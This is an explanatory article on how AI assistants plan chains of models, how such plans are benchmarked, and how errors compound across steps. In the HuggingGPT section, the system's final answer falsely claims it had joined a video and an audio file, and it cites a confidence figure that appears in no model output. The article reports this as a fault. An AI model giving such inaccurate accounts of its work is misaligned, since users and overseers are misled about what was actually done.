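# Assistants that recommend chains of AI models: how they plan, how the plans are tested, and how errors compound

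## Chains of models and how their reliability is counted

Many AI models do one job. A speech recogniser turns recorded speech into text, a translation model turns text in one language into text in another, and a speech synthesiser reads text aloud. Someone who has a clip of spoken English and wants it back as spoken French can run the three in that order, feeding each model the output of the one before:

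English speech → *speech recognition* → English text → *translation* → French text → *speech synthesis* → French speech

A component model does one step of a larger task, and a chain is a series of component models that each use the output of an earlier one. *AI Chains* (2021) used the word more narrowly, for a problem split into small steps that the same language model works through one at a time. The same approach works with different models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for public use, notes in its online course chapter *Speech-to-speech translation* that three-stage chains for this task used to power many commercial products, including Google Translate. Such a chain is easy to build because existing models fit together without further training. But every extra model adds delay, and an early mistake affects every later step.

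A user who does not know which models exist, or which fit together, needs help building a chain. Some assistants take a request in ordinary words and propose the models and their order. The part that does this is called the planner, and it is usually a language model itself.

*Bel Esprit* (Kim, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) represents a planner's proposals as graphs. The nodes are inputs, outputs and functions such as translation, and the edges are the data that flow between them. Dubbing a video takes more than a chain, because the sound track goes both to the recogniser and directly to the synthesiser, where it serves as a reference recording, presumably so that the French voice resembles the original speaker's. If the user also wants German and Spanish, one English transcript feeds three translators. Such a graph, which may branch and rejoin, is called a pipeline, and a chain is a pipeline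 without branches.

### What an assistant does with a request

The assistant has to understand the request before it can plan. "Dub my clip in French" doesn't specify what language the clip is in, or whether the user wants a finished video or only a new soundtrack. The assistant then splits the task into steps and connects them. Even the right steps will fail if they are connected wrongly, for example if a text translator receives audio. A person or a program must also choose a model for each step, run the models, and report the result to the user.

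Choosing models can take a lot of work even when the steps are agreed. *Speech-to-Speech Translation Pipelines* (2025) describes a search for the best way to translate speech between French and Turkish and between French and Pashto. The project tested all 24 combinations of four recognisers, three translators and two synthesisers, and every chain had the same graph.

An assistant can also propose a chain without running it. *Jigsaw* (Lin and Martelaro, 2023) presents a tool for designers that shows AI models as puzzle pieces on a canvas. Its Assembly Assistant sends a language model the user's task and a list of 39 available models, and gets back a proposed chain. It then prompts the language model to check whether it understood and completed the task, used only models from the list, matched each output to the next input, and followed the right format. The chain appears on the canvas, where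 the designer can change it before running it and can look at the output of every piece. One of the ten designers who tried the tool wanted a video game character to fly like Superman but didn't know how to achieve this. The assistant proposed a reference picture, a model that extracts a pose from it, and an image generator that follows the pose. He used a wooden mannequin to supply the pose.

*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) instead plans, picks models, runs them and writes up the result without waiting for anyone to approve the plan. This saves the user work, but it also removes the chance for a person to catch a bad plan before it runs. How much such a check helps depends on who does it. Jigsaw's users found its assistant weaker on ambiguous or very complicated tasks, where a newcomer would probably find a bad chain hardest to spot.

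### Wrong plans and wrong outputs

The French clip can come out wrong in two ways. One is a planning error, in which a step in the pipeline is missing, unnecessary, out of order or wrongly connected. Kim and colleagues give two examples from dubbing. In the first, the planner sends the extracted audio directly to the translator, which accepts only text. A simple program can catch this by comparing data types. In the second, the planner leaves out translation and passes the English transcript to a French synthesiser. The data types match in this case, so the error can be found only by comparing the plan with the user's request.

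In an execution error, the pipeline is right, but a component model fails or returns a wrong output. For example, a speech recogniser outputs "fifty" when the speaker said "fifteen", and the later models translate the wrong number and convert it to speech. A poor choice of model also counts as an execution error, since the graph is still correct.

The remedies differ, because improving the recogniser won't supply a missing translator. In *m&m's*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out that several older benchmarks for tool-using systems contain no correct plans to compare with. When a system fails on one of them, nobody can tell whether the planner or one of its tools caused the failure. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) scores the plan separately, so a high planning score with a low rate of successful execution suggests that the problem is in execution.

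Planning and execution errors are hard to tell apart in practice. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a framework for evaluating AI agents, instructs its graders to examine the plan first because execution failures often begin there. When a recogniser garbles a noisy clip, the failure looks like an execution error, but perhaps the plan should have included a step to remove the noise.

### Three questions a test can ask

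Some tests of an assistant check whether the proposed pipeline matches a reference plan, which the benchmark treats as correct. Others measure the pass rate, which is the share of pipelines that run without a technical error, or the resolve rate, which is the share whose final output does what the user wanted.

A good answer to one of these questions is weak evidence about the others. Ma and colleagues state that their pass rate measures whether a plan can run, not whether it is correct. The dubbing plan without a translator would probably pass, because the French synthesiser would read the English words aloud and no program would crash. *ASPERA* (2025), which tests language models on writing programs for complicated requests, found that programs that ran but failed the task made up a larger share of the errors of more capable models. Crashes made up a larger share of weaker models' errors,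 and repairing a crash by hand often left a program that was still wrong. So as planners improve, the pass rate becomes a worse measure of whether users got what they asked for.

Comparing a plan with a reference takes less compute, because the models don't have to run. To give partial credit, evaluators usually use precision, recall and F1. Suppose the reference plan is recognition, translation, synthesis, and the planner proposes recognition, summarisation, synthesis. Precision is the share of proposed steps that are in the reference, here 2 out of 3. Recall is the share of reference steps that the planner proposed, also 2 out of 3. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.67.

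*TaskBench* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) computes one F1 score for the steps and another for the connections between them. The reference plan has two connections, recognition to translation and translation to synthesis. The faulty plan contains neither, so its F1 for connections is 0. For chains, *TaskBench* also computes the normalised edit distance, where lower is better. This is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the proposed plan into the reference, scaled by length. If the scaling divides by the length of the longer plan, one substitution in a plan of three steps gives 0.33.

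The measures can disagree sharply, as four proposals for the same request show:

| Proposed plan | Precision | Recall | F1, steps | F1, connections | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| recognition, summarisation, synthesis | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| recognition, synthesis | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.33 |
| translation, recognition, synthesis | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.67 |
| direct speech-to-French-text, synthesis | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.67 |

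The plan in the third row has its steps in an impossible order but still gets a perfect F1 for steps, because that measure ignores order. The last plan uses one model to go directly from English speech to French text. It is the only one of the four that would give the user spoken French, but it has the lowest F1 for steps. Ma and colleagues partly address this problem by supplementing the single reference plan with generated alternatives, which use substitute tools that people have checked. This helps only to the extent that the benchmark's makers can foresee the alternatives.

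### The product rule

Suppose now that the plan is right and only execution errors remain. How often will the chain succeed? If every step has to be right, the probability of success for three steps is

P(1 right) × P(2 right, given 1 right) × P(3 right, given 1 and 2 right).

This holds for any chain. If the steps fail independently, the conditional probabilities reduce to the steps' separate success rates, and the chain's success rate is their product, p₁ × p₂ × p₃ for three steps. When all n steps have the same rate p, the product is pⁿ.

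If each step has a success rate of 0.95, three steps all succeed with probability 0.95³ = 0.857, and ten with probability 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599. A chain of fourteen steps fails more often than it succeeds. *GraphFlow* (Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi, 2026) gives the figure for a rate of 0.90 per step, at which a ten-step process finishes correctly only about 35% of the time. For a ten-step chain to succeed 90% of the time, each step needs a success rate of about 0.99, the tenth root of 0.90.

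*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) shows that if each of N steps fails with probability ε, the chain succeeds with probability at most e^(−εN). For ten steps with a 5% failure rate each, this bound is 0.607, close to the exact value of 0.599. The bound depends only on εN, the expected number of errors in the whole chain, so a chain twice as long needs about half the error rate per step to be equally reliable.

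Engineers have long used the same rule for hardware, where it is known as Lusser's law. NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"?*, part of a handbook by the US standards institute, states two assumptions behind it: the parts fail independently, and the first failure brings down the system. AI systems can violate both, along with two more assumptions that matter for chains of models: that nothing repairs a failure and, for the short form pⁿ, that all steps are equally hard.

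The assumption that models fail independently matters most in long chains. Suppose each of the three dubbing models fails on 5 clips in 100. The chain succeeds on 95 clips if all three models fail on the same five noisy clips, and on 85 if they fail on fifteen different ones. Multiplying their success rates, under the assumption of independence, gives 85.7, near the bottom of that range. For ten steps with the same failure rate, the range is 50 to 95 and multiplying gives 59.9.

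*Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) argues that clustered errors, where one wrong assumption spoils everything after it, can push a chain's true success rate below pⁿ. This is hard to accept if p is each step's actual success rate within the chain, since clustering concentrates the errors in fewer outputs and leaves more outputs free of them. Later errors make an output worse, but it had already failed at the first one. The true rate does fall below pⁿ when p was measured under easier conditions than those in the chain. For example, a translation model may have a success rate of 0.95 on edited text but 0.85 on raw transcripts without punctuation, even when every word is correct. A chain with that model between two steps that each succeed at 0.95 then succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.767.

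Unequal difficulty can raise or lower a chain's success rate. Steps with success rates of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.95, but their product is 0.853, slightly below the 0.857 for three equal steps. Differences between requests raise the chain's success rate instead. If no step ever fails on half the clips, and each step has a success rate of 0.90 on the other half, the average is again 0.95, but a ten-step chain succeeds on 67% of clips instead of 60%.

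Repairing failed steps can change the result far more. If the system notices every failure and one fresh attempt succeeds 95% of the time, each step's success rate rises from 0.95 to 0.9975, and ten steps succeed with probability 0.975. In a hardware example from the NIST handbook, a space probe's single computer has a 45% chance of surviving a two-year mission, and adding a spare that switches on when the first fails raises the chance to 81%. Software checks are seldom this dependable. A checker that fixes half of the bad outputs but spoils 4% of the good ones lowers a step's success rate from 0.95 to 0.937, and the three-step chain's from 0.857 to 0.823. Morris and colleagues expect real workflows to do better or worse than the rule predicts, because retries and human fallback can improve reliability, and shared outages are among the complications.

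Finally, some errors do no harm. The recogniser may misspell a word that the translator still renders correctly. If two in five of the recogniser's errors are harmless, its effective success rate is 0.97, and the dubbing chain succeeds with probability 0.875. Small flaws can also add up to a failure even when every step counts as correct. A transcript without a question mark may count as correct, and so may its translation as a statement, but the French listener hears an assertion instead of a question. If this spoils 3% of the clips on which every step counted as correct, the chain's success rate falls from 0.857 to 0.832.

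## HuggingGPT: a language model that plans, picks models and runs them

In early 2023 ChatGPT could read and write only text, while Hugging Face hosted many models that worked with pictures, speech and video. Developers often publish such a model with a model card, which describes its purpose, inputs, licence and test results. HuggingGPT, released by Shen and colleagues in March 2023, uses these descriptions to let a language model manage the other models. Adding a model to the system requires only a description, with no change to the language model or its prompts.

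Other researchers were using language models to control other programs at about the same time. *Visual ChatGPT* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2023) connected ChatGPT to a set of image models that people could use in conversation, and *TaskMatrix.AI* (2023) proposed linking a language model to millions of programming interfaces. Two other systems had the language model write a program instead of a list of steps. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) introduced VisProg, which used GPT-3 to combine ready-made modules, and *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) introduced a system that wrote ordinary Python code. HuggingGPT was unusual in choosing its models from a public repository while it handled the request.

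### The four stages

The first stage is planning. The system sends ChatGPT the user's request with a list of the task types it supports (24 in 2023), a few worked examples and the earlier conversation. ChatGPT returns a list of steps, each with four slots. The slot "task" names the type of work, "id" numbers the step, "dep" lists the steps that must finish first, and "args" holds the inputs. One of the worked examples makes a picture of a girl reading a book, in the pose of the person in a photograph called e3.jpg:

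| task | id | dep | args |
|---|---|---|---|
| pose-detection | 0 | −1 | image: e3.jpg |
| pose-text-to-image | 1 | 0 | text: "a girl reading a book"; image: resource-0 |

The −1 means that pose detection doesn't depend on any other step. The image generator depends on step 0, and its second input, resource-0, is a placeholder for that step's output. ChatGPT uses a placeholder because it writes the whole list before any model has run.

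In a longer demonstration, the user also asked for a spoken description of the image. HuggingGPT turned this request into six steps: pose detection, image generation, object detection, image classification, captioning and speech synthesis. The third, fourth and fifth steps describe the image in different ways, which gives the system more material for its answer.

The second stage chooses a model for each step. The system keeps only the models of the right task type, ranks them by their number of downloads on Hugging Face, and gives ChatGPT the names, metadata and descriptions of the top few (K in the paper). ChatGPT returns the name of one model and a reason for choosing it. The system needs a shortlist because the descriptions of all the suitable models wouldn't fit into one prompt.

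The system then runs the models. Once the pose detector has finished, the system replaces resource-0 with the actual output and starts the image generator. Steps that don't depend on each other run at the same time. The system uses a local copy of the chosen model if it has one, and otherwise calls the model over the internet.

Finally, ChatGPT receives the request, the plan, the chosen models and their outputs, and writes an answer. This last stage can correct an earlier error or hide one, and the paper's examples include both. In one, a user asks what animal a picture shows and what it is doing. The classifier returned "tiger" with a score of 0.89, but the captioner described a zebra lying on a rock. ChatGPT answered that the animal was a tiger lying down, apparently avoiding the captioner's mistake because the classifier had also identified the animal. But it also reported 77.8% confidence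 that the animal was lying down, a figure that appears nowhere in the printed outputs. The model that answered this part of the question had given "sitting" a higher score than "laying down".

Another user asked for a dubbed video of an astronaut walking in space. The plan had one step to make the video and one to make the speech, but none to join them, so the system produced two separate files. The language model nevertheless wrote in its answer that it had combined the video and the audio. Anyone who read only the answer would have missed the planning error.

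### Downloads as a sign of quality

A second fault in the astronaut example is that the sentence to be spoken was in English, but the name of the chosen speech synthesiser contains "es", the code for Spanish. Filtering by task type can't prevent this, because Spanish and English synthesisers both turn text into speech. Matching anything more specific than the task type depends on the download ranking and on how well the language model reads the descriptions.

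Shen and colleagues justify the ranking in a footnote, suggesting that downloads reflect popularity and quality "to some extent". According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, every request for certain files in a model's repository counts as one download, even if it retrieves only information about the file and not the file itself. A single server that requests such a file every hour could add 24 downloads a day, as many as 24 new users would.

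Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, tested how well downloads predict performance. They ran the 500 most downloaded sentiment analysis models, which label a text as positive, neutral or negative, on tweets, product reviews and financial text. The rank correlation between downloads and scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.27, where 1 means the rankings agree perfectly. When the researchers trained every model further on the same data before testing, some correlations became negative.

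One model in the test ranked 12th by downloads but 266th by its score on the easier tweets. It was made for German and the tweets were in English, which explains the gap more simply than Kadasi and colleagues' suspicion that popular models attract users because they are visible, whatever their quality. The model may serve its German users very well. A download count combines people with different needs, so an assistant couldn't use even a count of satisfied users to determine which model suits a particular request.

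Choosing a model by popularity is still better than choosing at random. In *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026) tested more than 2,000 variants of four open language models. Among the variants of Llama 3.1 8B, a randomly chosen one answered 60.1% of a general set of questions correctly, and the best of the popular versions answered 71.3%. Many uploads are poor or broken, and ranking by downloads keeps most of those off a shortlist, but it also excludes the best ones. A rarely downloaded variant of the same model solved 96.0% of a sample of maths problems, against 83.2% for the best popular version. Picking the winner from hundreds of candidates on one sample inflates its score a little, though probably not by 13 points.

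A language model with a longer shortlist wouldn't necessarily find these better models, because it can judge them only by their descriptions. More than 90% of the strong but obscure models that Kahana and colleagues found had no test results for the tasks they were good at. Kadasi and colleagues judged that about 80% of the popular sentiment models lacked detailed information about the model, its training and its evaluation, and that about 88% of the developers overstated their model's performance. The download ranking may help a little, because popular models give a language model more to read. *Learning From the Best* (2026) compared 66,909 models and found that popular ones had longer model cards and more code examples.

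*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) recommends considering likes, trends and benchmark results as well as downloads when choosing a model, and *HugSelect* (2026) is a decision aid that uses several criteria. A more direct method is to test the candidates. Kahana and colleagues gave them all the same few questions, dropped most of them early and used the remaining questions to test the best. With an average of 50 questions per model, they found models whose average rank was between 1.6 and 3.6 in the four families. That is little work for a step that will run thousands of times, but a lot for a single picture of a girl reading a book.

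### Planning scores in 2023

Shen and colleagues first tested planning without running any models. They collected 3,497 requests and had GPT-4 write the reference plans. Of these, 1,450 needed a single step, 1,917 needed a chain of steps ("sequential" requests in the paper) and 130 needed a pipeline that could branch ("graph" requests).

GPT-3.5 chose the right step for 52.62% of single requests. Its F1 for steps was 51.92% on sequential requests and 51.91% on graph requests. Vicuna-7b, a small open model, scored 23.86%, 22.89% and 18.66% on the same three measures. For graph requests, which often have more than one good solution, GPT-4 also judged whether each plan was correct and accepted 50.48% of GPT-3.5's plans.

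These scores cover only the types of the steps and ignore their inputs, so a plan that sends the wrong file to the right kind of model loses no points. One of the paper's examples, at least as printed, contains this mistake. A user had the system turn a photograph into an outline drawing, then asked for a new picture based on the drawing. The second plan gave the image generator the original photograph instead. Both files are images, so a check of data types would also have missed the error. *TaskBench*, which came later from much the same group, scores the connections between steps separately.

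The reference plans are another weakness, because a plan can match GPT-4's and still be wrong. In a separate experiment that varied the examples in the prompt, GPT-4 chose the reference step for at most 67.52% of single requests. GPT-4 presumably wrote those references too, because the paper's only other set of reference plans has no single requests. The experiment also showed that varied examples help a weaker planner more. When the examples covered ten task types instead of two, GPT-3.5's accuracy on single requests rose from 43.31% to 52.83%, while GPT-4's rose only from 65.59% to 67.52%.

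For a stricter test, experts wrote the reference plans for 46 complex requests, 24 of them sequential and 22 graph. GPT-4 got 41.36% of the sequential plans and 58.33% of the graph plans right, and GPT-3.5 got 18.18% and 20.83%. GPT-4 therefore got about ten sequential and thirteen graph plans right, which is too few to conclude that graph requests are easier for it. GPT-3.5's F1 on graph requests was 16.45% against the experts' plans, compared with 51.91% against GPT-4's. Perhaps the experts' requests were harder, or perhaps GPT-3.5 plans more like GPT-4 than like a person. We can't tell which from these scores because the two sets contain different requests.

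### From sound plans to satisfied users

Three experts also judged the whole system on 130 requests. The researchers wrote each request by combining three to five task types. The appendix defines three measures. The passing rate is a pass rate, counted separately for plans and for model choices, and the success rate is a resolve rate. Rationality is the share of plans, or of model choices, that sensibly fit the request.

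| Language model | Plans that can run | Rational plans | Rational model choices | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91.22% | 78.47% | 84.29% | 63.08% |
| Vicuna-13b | 79.41% | 58.41% | not reported | 15.64% |
| Alpaca-13b | 51.04% | 32.17% | not reported | 6.92% |

Shen and colleagues report these rates side by side and don't combine them, but the product rule gives a rough estimate of how often requests should succeed. If a request succeeds whenever both the plan and the model choices are rational, and the two are independent, GPT-3.5 should succeed on 0.7847 × 0.8429 = 66.1% of requests. It succeeded on 63.08%. The difference is about four requests out of 130, well within what chance could produce in a sample of this size. Multiplying GPT-3.5's passing rates, 91.22% for plans and 93.89% for model choices, gives a much worse estimate of 85.6%.

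But the close match doesn't show that the two stages fail independently. The meaning of the product depends on whether the experts judged the model choices once per request or once per step, and on whether they also judged the choices made for bad plans. Both points are unclear from the appendix.

If the experts judged one set of model choices per request, and only where the plan was rational, then 84.29% is already a conditional probability, and 66.1% of requests had both a rational plan and rational choices, whether or not the stages are independent. To reach 63.08%, about 95% of those requests would have to succeed at the remaining steps, running the models and writing the answer. That seems high for 2023 models working several steps in a row, so some requests with a flawed plan or a poor choice of model probably satisfied the experts anyway.

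If the experts judged the model choices for every plan, including the bad ones, the share of cases where both the plan and the choices were rational could be from 62.8% to 78.5%. It is lowest if all the bad choices were made for good plans, and highest if they were all made for bad plans.

If 84.29% is a rate per step, the chance that all three choices in a three-step request are rational is 0.8429³ = 0.599. Multiplying this by the planning rate gives 47.0%. The measured success rate is far higher, so bad choices would have to be harmless quite often or be concentrated in a few requests.

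On any of these readings, two stages that each look fairly good can together leave more than a third of users without what they asked for. Identifying which stage failed in a particular case would require the verdicts for each request, not just the published averages.

The weaker language models failed far more often after planning. Vicuna's plans were rational in 58.41% of cases, but only 15.64% of its requests succeeded. Even if every success came from a rational plan, only 27% of Vicuna's rational plans succeeded, compared with 80% for GPT-3.5. HuggingGPT uses the same language model to plan, choose the models and write the answer, so a weak one can make errors at every stage, and its planning score alone is a poor guide to errors in the later stages.

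Outsiders can't repeat these tests on the original requests because the evaluation data were never released, according to *From an LLM Swarm to a PDDL-Empowered HIVE* (Vyas, Graux and colleagues, 2025). Vyas and colleagues tested HuggingGPT on 100 requests of their own and scored its final output as correct in 53% of cases.

### Limitations and later planners

Shen and colleagues list four limitations. The quality of a plan depends on the language model, and nothing guarantees that the plan is workable or the best one available. The system is slow because each request requires several calls to the language model. The limited length of prompts restricts how many models the system can choose from. The language model sometimes fails to follow the required format or gives a wrong answer, which can interrupt the process.

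Longer prompts alone wouldn't solve the third problem. *Agent Planning Benchmark* added between two and ten irrelevant but similar-looking tools to the list a planner could choose from. GPT-5, a 2025 model, got the whole plan right 77.3% of the time without the extra tools and 55.4% with them. So there is still a reason to keep a shortlist short, even when the full list fits in the prompt.

The first limitation has eased considerably. On the same benchmark's main set of requests, which needed a complete plan in advance, GPT-5 got 74.5% right and Gemini 3 Pro 71.3%, compared with 19.5% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. These requests differ from HuggingGPT's, so these scores can't be compared directly with its 2023 scores.

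HuggingGPT also makes its whole plan before it has any results. AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two experimental agents from around the same time, chose one step at a time. Shen and colleagues thought neither approach was clearly better. Planning step by step requires many more calls to the language model, and one bad prediction can send the system into an endless loop. Planning everything at once takes only one call, but any step in the plan may be wrong.

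In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, all twelve models scored higher when they saw earlier results and had to choose only what came next. GPT-4o's score rose from 19.5% to 57.6%, and GPT-5's from 74.5% to 77.4%. The step-by-step test is easier, however, because a model has to get only the next one to three actions right. If a task took five such decisions, each with an independent 77.4% chance of being right, a model would get all five right only 28% of the time. The advantage of working step by step has to come from noticing and repairing mistakes. A planner that checked its results before answering could have noticed that the astronaut video still had no sound.

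## TaskBench and m&m's: scoring a proposed plan

In the tests of HuggingGPT, GPT-4 or human experts wrote reference plans for existing requests. TaskBench, which Shen and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from a plan whose steps fit together and has GPT-4 write a request that the plan would answer. This produced 17,331 samples, compared with the 46 requests for which experts wrote plans in the HuggingGPT tests.

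### Working backwards from a plan

TaskBench starts with a graph of tools. Each tool is a node, and an edge joins two tools if one outputs the type of data that the other needs as input. For example, a speech recogniser outputs text, so an edge runs from it to a translator. The first set, from Hugging Face, has 23 tools, each for one type of AI task, and 225 edges. The second has 40 multimedia tools, such as file downloaders and video editors, and 449 edges. The third has 40 everyday services, such as shopping and web search. Its edges mean only that one service can follow another, and because any service can follow any other, there are 40 × 39 = 1,560 of them.

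A program then samples a piece of the graph, which can be a single tool, a chain or a branching pipeline, with up to ten tools. One chain of multimedia tools runs as follows:

audio downloader → noise reduction → audio effects → audio splicer

GPT-4 receives a piece like this, writes a matching user request, and fills in the inputs for each step. For this chain, the user wants an audio file from a web address, with less background noise and a 50% reverb effect, combined with example.wav. A language model and simple rules then filter out samples whose plans no longer match the sampled piece, and human experts review the requests.

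Working backwards guarantees that the available tools can do what the request asks. Real users sometimes ask for things that no available tool can do, and this test doesn't measure whether a planner would detect such requests. The request also tends to list the steps in order, as the audio example does. A real user might only ask for the recording to sound as if it came from a concert hall, leaving the planner to work out the steps.

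Matching data types don't guarantee a sensible task either. In one sample, the user asks to turn music into a picture, merge it with another image, change its colours and style, and extract any text from the result. Three experts rated the naturalness of 50 samples at 3.89 out of 5 on average. The rating fell to 3.44 when GPT-4 saw the tools but not the edges between them, and to 2.18 when it chose the tools itself. The graph helps, but the experts' definition of naturalness included how typical the connections between tools were, which favours a method that supplies the connections.

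Some faulty samples get through the filters. Shen and colleagues found errors in 18 of 148 samples, about 12%. In one faulty sample, a user wants to find articles about climate change, analyse their sentiment, and translate any non-English ones into English. The reference plan analyses the sentiment first and then translates the result instead of the articles, so a planner that sensibly translated the articles first would lose points.

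### Scoring steps, connections and inputs

Node F1 and edge F1 are the F1 scores for steps and for connections described earlier. Some versions of node F1, such as the one in *DiG-Plan* (2026), compare sets of tools, so they don't count how many times a plan calls each tool. If a user wants a video dubbed in French, German and Spanish, a plan that calls the translator once has the same set of tools as a plan that calls it three times.

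TaskBench adds two scores for the inputs, or arguments, of each step. One checks whether the planner gave each tool the right kinds of argument, and the other also checks their values. The audio request shows why these scores are useful. GPT-3.5 left out the downloader and sent the web address straight to noise reduction. CodeLlama 13B, a small open model, also left out the downloader and never used the user's recording. It sent example.wav to noise reduction instead, and later combined that file with a processed copy of it.

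| Proposed plan | Node F1 | Edge F1 | Argument names | Argument values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

These figures follow from the two plans if we count a reference to an earlier step as correct whenever it points to the right output. Both plans name the same three tools, so their node scores are equal. But CodeLlama's plan can't work, while GPT-3.5's might if the noise reduction tool accepts web addresses.

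GPT-4 was the best planner on all three sets of tools:

| Tools | Node F1 | Edge F1 | Argument names | Argument values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 81.54 | 54.70 | 77.31 | 60.86 |
| Multimedia | 90.90 | 69.27 | 87.06 | 72.31 |
| Everyday services | 96.91 | 80.53 | 97.02 | 71.14 |

Connections score lower than steps partly because a connection counts only if both of the steps it links are right. If GPT-4 named each Hugging Face step correctly 81.54% of the time, independently of the others, it would get both steps right 66.5% of the time. This estimate is rough because F1 isn't a probability, but it suggests that a good part of the gap comes from wrong steps.

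The rest comes from choosing the right steps but connecting them wrongly. Many tools both take and produce images, so the data types often allow several orders, and the planner has to infer the right one from the request. The clearest example is the everyday services, where GPT-4's node F1 on branching requests was 96.41 but its edge F1 was 42.01. On chains, its edge F1 was 83.47. In a chain, the planner can often follow the order in which the request mentions the steps, but this doesn't work for a branching plan. If two errands don't depend on each other, their order in the reference plan may also be arbitrary.

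Getting a whole plan right is harder still. GPT-4 matched the reference exactly on 96.16% of requests that needed one tool, 60.39% of those that needed three, 41.58% of those that needed five and 25.00% of those that needed eight. From three tools upwards, the product rule fits quite well with a success rate of 0.845 per step, predicting 60% for three tools, 43% for five and 26% for eight. The single-tool rate would predict 73% for eight, so choosing a tool within a longer plan seems considerably harder than choosing one alone.

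### Adding tools that work

No one can run a TaskBench plan, because the tools exist only as descriptions and files such as example.wav don't exist. Ma and colleagues therefore gave m&m's 33 working tools: 13 AI models, 11 image-processing functions and 9 online services. They also took real images, texts and recordings from existing datasets. GPT-4 still wrote the requests from sampled chains and was told not to name the tools. But a rule-based program wrote most of each reference plan, and GPT-4 only reworded some of the text inputs.

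Three computer science students judged whether each of the 4,427 plans would fully resolve its request. All three approved 1,565 plans, or 35%. On average, two annotators agreed 75.75% of the time. With three yes-or-no votes, either all three pairs agree or exactly one does. If u is the share of plans with unanimous votes, then u + (1 − u) ÷ 3 = 0.7575, so u is about 64%. Assuming the agreement rate covers all 4,427 plans, the annotators unanimously rejected about 28% and disagreed on about 36%.

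The researchers kept only the unanimously approved plans. They then removed those with poor outputs and some of the many that involved image generation, which left 882 test requests: 70 for one tool, 159 for two and 653 for three. This filtering makes the reference plans more trustworthy, but it also removes many requests on which reasonable people disagree, and users' real requests will include more of those.

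### Planning at once or step by step

Ma and colleagues had ten language models plan in two ways. Either the model wrote the whole plan at once, or it chose one step, received feedback and then chose the next. All ten had a higher F1 for tools when they planned at once. The largest difference was 21.8 points, for GPT-3.5. The table shows how often two of the models chose exactly the right tools in the right order, when the only feedback was whether the program could read their answers:

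| Tools needed | GPT-4, at once | GPT-4, step by step | GPT-3.5, at once | GPT-3.5, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.57% | 84.29% | 74.29% | 67.14% |
| 2 | 80.50% | 70.44% | 72.96% | 28.93% |
| 3 | 67.38% | 57.12% | 54.82% | 11.79% |

Step-by-step planning also required GPT-4 to process more input, about 8,900 tokens (short pieces of text) per request, compared with about 2,200 when it planned all the steps at once.

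The main problem was that the models stopped too early. After a message that a step had succeeded, they tended to end the task as if the whole request were complete, even if it needed more steps. This also explains why GPT-4 had no trouble with one-tool requests, where stopping after the first step is correct. When GPT-4 also received the results of running each step, its accuracy on three-tool requests fell from 57.12% to 44.10%.

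*Agent Planning Benchmark* reports the opposite result, but its step-by-step test covered only the next few actions, while m&m's scored the whole plan, so the two findings are compatible. Newer models also seem less prone to stopping early. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, GPT-4o ended the task prematurely in 2.7% of step-by-step cases and GPT-5 in 0.8%.

*DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives further reason to blame the success messages. It had 14 language models plan with 26 AI tools for disaster response, such as flood prediction and damage assessment. No tools ran, so there were no success messages. When the models reasoned and chose tools one step at a time, they got 54.29% of plans exactly right on average, compared with 44.91% when they wrote the plan directly. Twelve of the 14 models did better step by step. Stopping early accounted for less than 2% of first errors with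 either method. Part of the gain probably came from the reasoning itself, because the average also rose, to 51.44%, when the models reasoned first and then wrote the whole plan at once.

### JSON or code

A planner can write its plan as JSON, a structured list with fixed fields for each tool and its inputs, or as a Python program. The format had little effect on tool selection, with F1 differing by less than 3 points for every model except Llama 2 7B, the smallest. But plans written as code crashed much more often. A common mistake was retrieving a tool's output incorrectly before passing it to the next tool. JSON plans contained this mistake less often because the format offers fewer ways to make it.

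The final results differed too. On 210 requests, a program compared each plan's output with the reference plan's output. GPT-4's JSON plans scored 60.51% and its code plans 54.49%. Gemini Pro's scored 44.25% and 34.28%. These 2024 results probably reflect those models more than the two formats, because language models have since become much better at programming.

### What feedback can repair

The third comparison tested three kinds of feedback. Parsing feedback tells the model whether its plan is readable. Verification feedback comes from a program that checks whether each tool exists, can take the previous tool's output, and has correctly named inputs. Execution feedback reports the output or the error message after the plan runs. The table shows what happened when models that planned at once received verification as well as parsing feedback:

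| Model | F1 for tools, parsing only | With verification | Pass rate, parsing only | With verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 42.27 | 38.82 | 38.10% | 68.03% |
| Llama 2 70B | 54.40 | 54.05 | 31.52% | 71.32% |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.52 | 79.87 | 89.46% | 96.15% |
| GPT-4 | 88.46 | 87.86 | 97.73% | 98.86% |
| GPT-4o | 89.28 | 89.06 | 96.37% | 98.98% |

The pass rate rose, often by a lot, but the choice of tools became slightly worse. The models were told in the feedback to fix only the faulty part of a plan, but they sometimes replaced or removed correct tools. The feedback could not flag these mistakes because this kind of verifier doesn't compare the plan with the request. Suppose a dubbing plan sends English speech directly to a text translator. The planner can fix the error by adding a speech recogniser, or by replacing the translator with some other tool that accepts audio. Both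 plans would pass the verifier, but the second would no longer translate the speech.

Verification did more than execution to correct the names of inputs. The verifier showed exactly where the error occurred, while an error message from a running tool could be so vague that it led to a wrong fix.

GPT-4's results show that a plan can run without working. With parsing feedback alone, 97.73% of its plans ran without an error, but only 70.63% contained the right tools in the right order. When people judged the outputs for 85 of the requests, they accepted 70.00%.

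### When several plans are right

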